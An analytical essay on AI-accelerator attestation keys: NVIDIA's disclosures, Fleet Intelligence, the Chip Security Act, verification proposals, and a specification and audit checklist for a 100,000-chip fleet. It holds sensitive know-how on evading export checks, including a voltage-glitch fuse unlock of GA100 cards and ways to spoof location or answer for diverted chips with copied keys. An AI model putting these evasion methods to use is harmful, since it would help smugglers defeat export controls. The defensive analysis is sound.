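A company that buys AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, must know what key hierarchy the maker provides now before it can demand a better one. NVIDIA publishes a good deal about how to check its GPUs' attestations and much less about how the keys got into the GPUs.

### What NVIDIA documents about its GPU keys

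An NVIDIA GPU signs its attestations with a key whose certificate chain ends at an NVIDIA root. According to the privacy notice for its attestation service, NVIDIA collects device certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. A verifier can therefore identify and block an individual GPU.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that a verifier receives for Ampere and Hopper GPUs, including whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the attestation. This suggests a layered design like DICE, in which new firmware gets a new signing key, though that is only an inference from one line. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs Hopper's protected mode from scattered sources, for lack of public specifications.

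NVIDIA discloses more about its network chips than about its GPUs. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a chain of six certificates in the ConnectX-9. The first three come with the device image, and the factory loads the fourth into write-protected memory. The chip generates the fifth and sixth at each start and signs its measurements with the sixth certificate's key. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the same arrangement for the BlueField-3. This arrangement would also suit a GPU, but the documents don't show whether NVIDIA's GPUs use it.

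For Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, NVIDIA writes only that the GPU's measurements are signed using "on-device certificates based on NVIDIA root of trust". It does not state there where the private key is generated or whether NVIDIA keeps a copy. Inspecting the certificate cannot show either, because it would look the same whether the key was generated on the chip or came from NVIDIA's HSM. A reviewer should treat both questions as open for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin until NVIDIA answers them in writing.

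AMD's published account of the VCEK covers its EPYC server processors, not its AI accelerators. Google and AMD have committed to Caliptra, but that commitment alone doesn't determine where a chip's secret is generated.

### What Fleet Intelligence attests

Fleet Intelligence is NVIDIA's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, which NVIDIA (2026) made generally available in May. A program called the agent runs on each server and reports to NVIDIA's cloud. It attests a GPU in four steps:

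1. The agent asks the GPU for its measurements.
2. The GPU signs them.
3. The agent sends the result to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares it with reference values that NVIDIA produces when it builds the GPU's firmware.
4. The service returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand.

According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the measurements cover the GPU's startup firmware, its fuses and the firmware the driver loads, but not the driver itself. The service monitors Hopper GPUs but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

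On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes NVIDIA as saying that customers can "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, enforces American export controls.

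NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a single leading AI developer uses roughly that many for training. NVIDIA's total may include Hopper GPUs, which the tool cannot attest. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that NVIDIA has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that NVIDIA has given neither a timetable nor its method for checking location.

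A GPU's signature proves its identity but not its location. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent reports from the server, including each GPU's serial number and the server's public IP address. If NVIDIA infers location from that address, an operator can disguise it by routing the traffic through a permitted country. The operator also controls the server and could run an altered agent. A smuggled GPU could then pass every check using its own key, without anyone extracting a secret.

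A time limit on the answer makes it harder to forward the challenge to a GPU elsewhere. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the challenger. Forwarding the challenge to a GPU 6,000 kilometres away and returning the answer takes at least 40 milliseconds. The limit can be tight only if the GPU signs quickly, and a limit of 100 milliseconds would allow a distance of 15,000 kilometres. Under a tight limit, an operator who wants to move the GPU farther away has to leave a copy of its key behind to answer in time. The key hierarchy affects how hard it is to cheat only when the operator needs that copy.

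### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. As of 4 December 2026, it was close to passing but not yet law. The journalist Eastland reports, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

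The Chip Security Act may not require attestation. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and the mechanisms it permits include software, hardware and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. The objection is sound, but random visits would address it.

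An industry group that includes NVIDIA had argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, NVIDIA had privately told the bill's sponsor, Bill Foster, that tracking was technically doable. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence also weakens the group's public objection, although a tool that works for cooperative customers may still fail against dishonest ones.

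### Writing locked fuses on the GA100

In November 2026, a researcher who publishes as Kate reported that she could write fuses in the GA100, the die in NVIDIA's A100 accelerator. NVIDIA had meant to lock these fuses permanently. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, she did this by disturbing the supply voltage while the chip started.

NVIDIA also sold the GA100 in a cheaper card for mining cryptocurrency, the CMP 170HX, with most of its memory and many of its computing units disabled. Kate increased the memory of an 8-gigabyte card to 80 gigabytes and its computing units from 70 to between 120 and 126, compared with 108 in a retail A100. Unlocking one card took between 1 and 48 hours. The result is not a working copy of an A100, because important functions remain untested or incomplete.

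She did not report extracting any key. The result still matters for attestation because someone can change a chip's capabilities without learning its key. Suppose a certificate states that chip 7 is a restricted model, slow enough to export. If its owner restores the missing units, chip 7 still produces valid signatures, and the verifier believes the chip is slower than it is.

Fuses may also record whether the chip allows debugging or which firmware is too old to run. Kate argues that burning a fuse should only make a chip more restricted, because burning is irreversible, whereas on the GA100 burning more fuses can relax restrictions. Poor write protection can also endanger secrets, as it did in AMD's Milan processors.

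A verifier can check for altered fuses if the GPU measures them, but legitimate repairs also change the measurement. On Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's diagnostics can burn fuses to disable a faulty memory channel. Drivers older than r550.127.05 did not accept the new state as valid, so attestation failed, and NVIDIA had to explain that this was not a security vulnerability. A specification should therefore list each permitted change, because if the verifier ignores all fuse mismatches, an owner can pass off an upgrade as a repair.

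NVIDIA can do little about GA100 cards already sold. The work doesn't show that Hopper or later GPUs have the same flaw, but it is a good reason to ask whether they do.

### What verification proposals require of keys

Several groups have proposed using AI chips to check compliance with laws or treaties. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that report their location, encrypted links that show which chips are working together, and chips that run only with a licence. These proposals rely more on keys than ordinary cloud security does, because the chip's owner is the party under suspicion and may be a government.

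Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out the requirements in most detail. A separate processor would monitor each accelerator from inside a sealed enclosure. It would store data so that nobody could falsify its claims with a stolen key, and it would authenticate itself to the monitors on other accelerators. It would accept a change to its rules only if enough of the parties named in advance approved, so an attacker could not change them by stealing one party's signing key.

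The protection the keys need depends on what the parties want to prove. For claims about past work, Petrie and Aarne consider it enough that tampering with many devices would leave visible evidence. For promises about future work, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can extract its keys. An inspector who later finds a broken seal cannot undo what the chip did in the meantime.

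A licensing scheme can work without a shared secret in the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by Petrie with up to 10,000 small blocks across the chip, each of which checks a signed licence before allowing part of the chip to work. The blocks contain public keys, so reading them would not help anyone forge a licence. Each block also generates a random nonce, which prevents reuse of an old licence if the random numbers are good. The design still needs an identity key if the licensing authority wants to know which chip a request comes from, and the authority's own signing key becomes worth stealing.

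The main objection is that all this relies on hardware assurances nobody has yet demonstrated. Ansari finds that treaty proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet meet the necessary standard, and that the most needed ones are the least mature. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour the approach, list robust protection against tampering as an open challenge. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once a manufacturer starts serious work, accelerators with built-in monitors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace those without them in leading AI development.

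Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computing today but probably could after a few years of serious effort, using purpose-built hardware and a data centre that the parties have verified together. Ansari proposes that cheating should leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections. That standard seems more achievable than a chip nobody can open.

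I think the objection is stronger for some uses than for others. A state with its own laboratories may well extract keys from today's chips, but a reseller trying to smuggle a few hundred GPUs may not have the means. An imperfect check could still stop the reseller.

### Specifying the keys for 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a maker is about to sell 100,000 accelerators (an invented figure) to data centres in several countries, and a regulator will be the verifier. The specification should begin with the claims the regulator wants to check, because checking each one takes something besides a key.

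| Claim | What the chip supplies | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| This is chip 7 | A signature on a fresh nonce | Chip 7's public key, from a register |
| It runs approved firmware | A signed measurement | Reference values and a minimum version |
| Its hardware limits are unchanged | A signed reading of its fuses | The settings recorded at sale and any approved repairs |
| It is at the approved site | A fast signed answer | A trusted challenger nearby, or an inspector |
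| It is attached to server 3 | A signed report naming the server's processor | The server's own attestation |
| It did no more than a stated amount of computing | A signed count | A counter that the owner cannot alter |

Someone who extracts chip 7's attestation key can supply everything in the middle column. Even if no key is extracted, a signed count is only as reliable as the counter that produced it. Ansari notes that the performance counters in current GPUs were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware.

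Each chip should generate its own root secret on the die, and the maker should have no way to export it. The regulator needs only the public keys, and 100,000 of them take up about 5 megabytes, so a master key would save almost no storage.

The maker should compare all 100,000 public keys for duplicates, but this is a weak test of the random number generator. If a faulty generator produced only 32 unpredictable bits per key, the comparison would have about a 69% chance of finding a duplicate. With 40 unpredictable bits, the chance would be less than 0.5%, although an attacker could still search all the possible keys. The maker therefore also has to test the raw noise source on sample chips.

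Some shared secrets can be eliminated. Chips can check firmware signatures with a public key, and a PUF can supply a different wrapping key for each chip. For debugging, the maker can sign a permit that names one chip and includes that chip's nonce, so a stolen permit enables debugging only on that chip. If the maker insists on encrypting its firmware, it can keep one shared decryption key, as long as no other key depends on it.

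The resulting hierarchy has separate branches:

```
Identity root, made on the die    → identity key → attestation key for current firmware
Storage root, made on the die     → keys for the owner's data
Product key, shared and secret    → firmware decryption only
Product key, shared and public    → firmware signature checks only
```

With two on-die roots, a software flaw in the storage system need not expose the chip's identity. This separation offers less protection against physical extraction, because both roots are in the same kind of fuses. As in DICE, the firmware should never receive the identity root.

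### Enrolling the chips and deciding which to accept

The factory should request a certificate only after a chip passes its final test, and someone outside the production team should compare the number of certificates with the number of finished chips. The maker then gives the regulator a register of each chip's serial number, public key and fuse settings. The register closes once it has 100,000 entries, so certificates that a thief later forges with the issuer's key are useless.

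The regulator must compare public keys, not just serial numbers. Otherwise, a thief with the issuer's key could certify a new key under chip 7's serial number and answer in its place.

The maker can also limit each issuing key to one factory. NVIDIA does this for the identity keys in its switches, using a root authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters and separate authorities for its manufacturing facilities. With five factories of equal output, each issuing key would cover 20,000 chips. Some hardware, including NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3, lets the owner add a second certificate, but NVIDIA does not support outside attestation certificates on the separate security chips in its switches.

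Next, the specification has to tie each GPU to its host to rule out borrowed GPU reports like the one in TEE.fail. The GPU's signed report should identify the processor it is attached to, and the regulator should record which GPUs belong to which server.

The fleet has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, with eight GPUs per server. If 2% of the GPUs need replacing each year, the regulator has to update about 38 pairings a week. If it accepts the operator's word for each change, a dishonest operator can report a diverted GPU as failed. Failed GPUs should therefore go back to the maker, which can check their serial numbers and keys.

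The regulator can then accept an attestation if it meets these conditions:

- the public key is in the register and the nonce is fresh;
- the firmware is recent enough and the fuses match the record;
- the chip is attached to its registered host and has not appeared elsewhere at the same time;
- the issuer has neither revoked nor suspended the certificate.

Operators need to decide in advance how the verifier will apply the last condition. NVIDIA's service can return a warning when a certificate is on hold, and software that looks only for a failure might let the GPU through. The verifier also needs a rule for when it cannot reach the revocation service. Even Intel's local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. The verifier should refuse to grant any permission it can't take back, such as the key to a model, until it has the certificate status.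 For a routine inventory check, it can try again the next day.

A missing answer also needs a deadline. Without one, an operator can report network trouble for months while the chip is somewhere else.

### What to replace after a leak

Before selling the chips, the maker should decide what it will replace after each kind of leak. The table assumes that the root secrets are in fuses or ROM, where nobody can change them, and that a batch contains 1,000 chips.

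| What has leaked | What must be replaced | Chips that need replacing |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet-wide identity key | The key in every chip | 100,000 |
| Master key for diversified identity keys | Every key derived from it | 100,000 |
| Batch identity key | The key in every chip of the batch | 1,000 |
| One chip's identity root | That chip's entry in the register | 1 |
| One chip's current attestation key | The firmware, which gives the chip a new key | 0 |
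| One factory's issuing key | 20,000 certificates, reissued from the register | 0 |
| Shared wrapping key | The root secrets of chips whose encrypted fuses may have been read | Uncertain, up to 100,000 |
| Shared firmware decryption key | The key in the next product | 0 |

Assuming one accelerator costs $30,000 to replace, replacing a batch would cost $30 million and replacing the whole fleet would cost $3 billion. A maker is unlikely to spend $3 billion on replacements. It would probably keep the chips in service and ask verifiers to trust them less, so the regulator would have to go back to physical inspections.

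If the keys are in rewritable memory, the maker can replace them remotely, but only if it can still recognise the genuine chips. After a fleet-wide key leaks, an attacker can impersonate any chip and request a new key. The maker then needs a separate update key that did not leak, or someone has to replace the keys in person.

Extracting an on-die root can be counted as exposing one chip only if the maker knows which chip lost its secret. After a software attack the maker may not know, so the plan should include a way to narrow down which chips may be compromised, such as a record of which ones ran vulnerable firmware. That record must come from outside the chips, because an attacker who has a chip's identity root can forge its firmware version reports.

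### Hiding 1,000 diverted chips

The value of unique keys depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an owner secretly moves 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators to a forbidden country. Each must still answer timed challenges under its own serial number, so the owner leaves a server with copies of their keys at the approved site to answer for them. Suppose another attacker wants an AI model's decryption key, which the developer sends to any genuine accelerator. The table shows how many chips each attacker must extract a key from.

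| Hierarchy | To answer for 1,000 diverted chips | To get a permission open to any genuine chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet-wide key | 1 | 1 |
| Batch keys, 1,000 chips per batch | 1 if the chips are from one batch, up to 100 if they are mixed | 1 |
| Diversified keys, master key in every chip | 1 | 1 |
| Diversified keys, master key only in the maker's HSM | 1,000 | 1 |
| On-die keys | 1,000 | 1 |

If each chip has a unique key, an owner hiding 1,000 diverted chips must extract 1,000 keys instead of one. In the cost model used earlier, this extraction work is the term that grows with the number of chips. If extracting a key takes two days with one set of instruments, the owner needs about five and a half years, or 200 days with ten sets. A software method that takes one minute per chip would take 17 hours.

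The owner also needs an extraction method that leaves the diverted chips usable. If extraction destroys 5% of 1,000 chips before yielding their keys, 50 serial numbers stop reporting. With ordinary failures at 2% a year, the regulator would expect about 20 and might investigate. An attacker who needs only one permission doesn't have this problem.

Random inspections can catch an owner who has extracted every key. If 1% of the chips are missing, checking 300 serial numbers chosen at random has a 95% chance of selecting at least one missing chip. The inspectors have to see each selected chip itself, at short notice, and connect their own equipment to it. Otherwise, a server with the copied keys could respond in place of a missing chip.

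The choice of key hierarchy does little to protect the permission to decrypt a model. An attacker who buys one accelerator and extracts its key can obtain the model's decryption key under any hierarchy. Unique keys let the developer see which chip received the permission and refuse that chip next time, but the attacker can keep the model.

The developer can do more by changing the rule, for instance by restricting the permission to named chips at sites it trusts.

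### Questions for the maker

An auditor can turn the specification into questions, each with evidence that someone other than the maker can examine.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Where is each chip's root secret generated? | The circuit design and ROM code for the whole path from noise source to fuses, and a witnessed run on the production line |
| Could anyone outside the chip have a copy? | A list of every system that handles the secret, and a test of whether the maker can certify firmware the chip has never run |
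| Which secrets are the same in two neighbouring chips? | A complete list of the inputs used to recover the root secret, including values in the circuit and ROM |
| Are the keys random? | Samples from the raw noise source, and a comparison of all the public keys |
| Can anyone change the fuses after sale? | A list of fuses that can relax a restriction, and laboratory tests of their write protection on finished chips |
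| Does every certificate belong to a finished chip? | Separate counts of tested dies, certificates, scrapped parts and shipped chips |
| Is the GPU attached to the server that claims it? | A trial in which the auditor submits a report from a GPU in a different server |
| What does the location claim rest on? | A trial in which the auditor forwards challenges to a distant chip |
| What happens to a suspended certificate? | A trial with a test chip whose certificate the maker has put on hold |
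| What will the maker replace after a leak? | A timed rehearsal for one chip, one factory key and the whole fleet |

The certification test in the second row comes from AMD's practice with the VCEK. The test can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because a maker that fails to produce such a certificate may still have a copy of the secret.

An auditor checking NVIDIA's GPUs could start with the certificate policies listed on NVIDIA's device identity service website, then ask for the key-generation design under a confidentiality agreement. A policy describes what the company intends, so the auditor still needs to watch the production line. A visit after the chips have shipped is much less useful, so the buyer should put the right to observe enrolment in the purchase contract.
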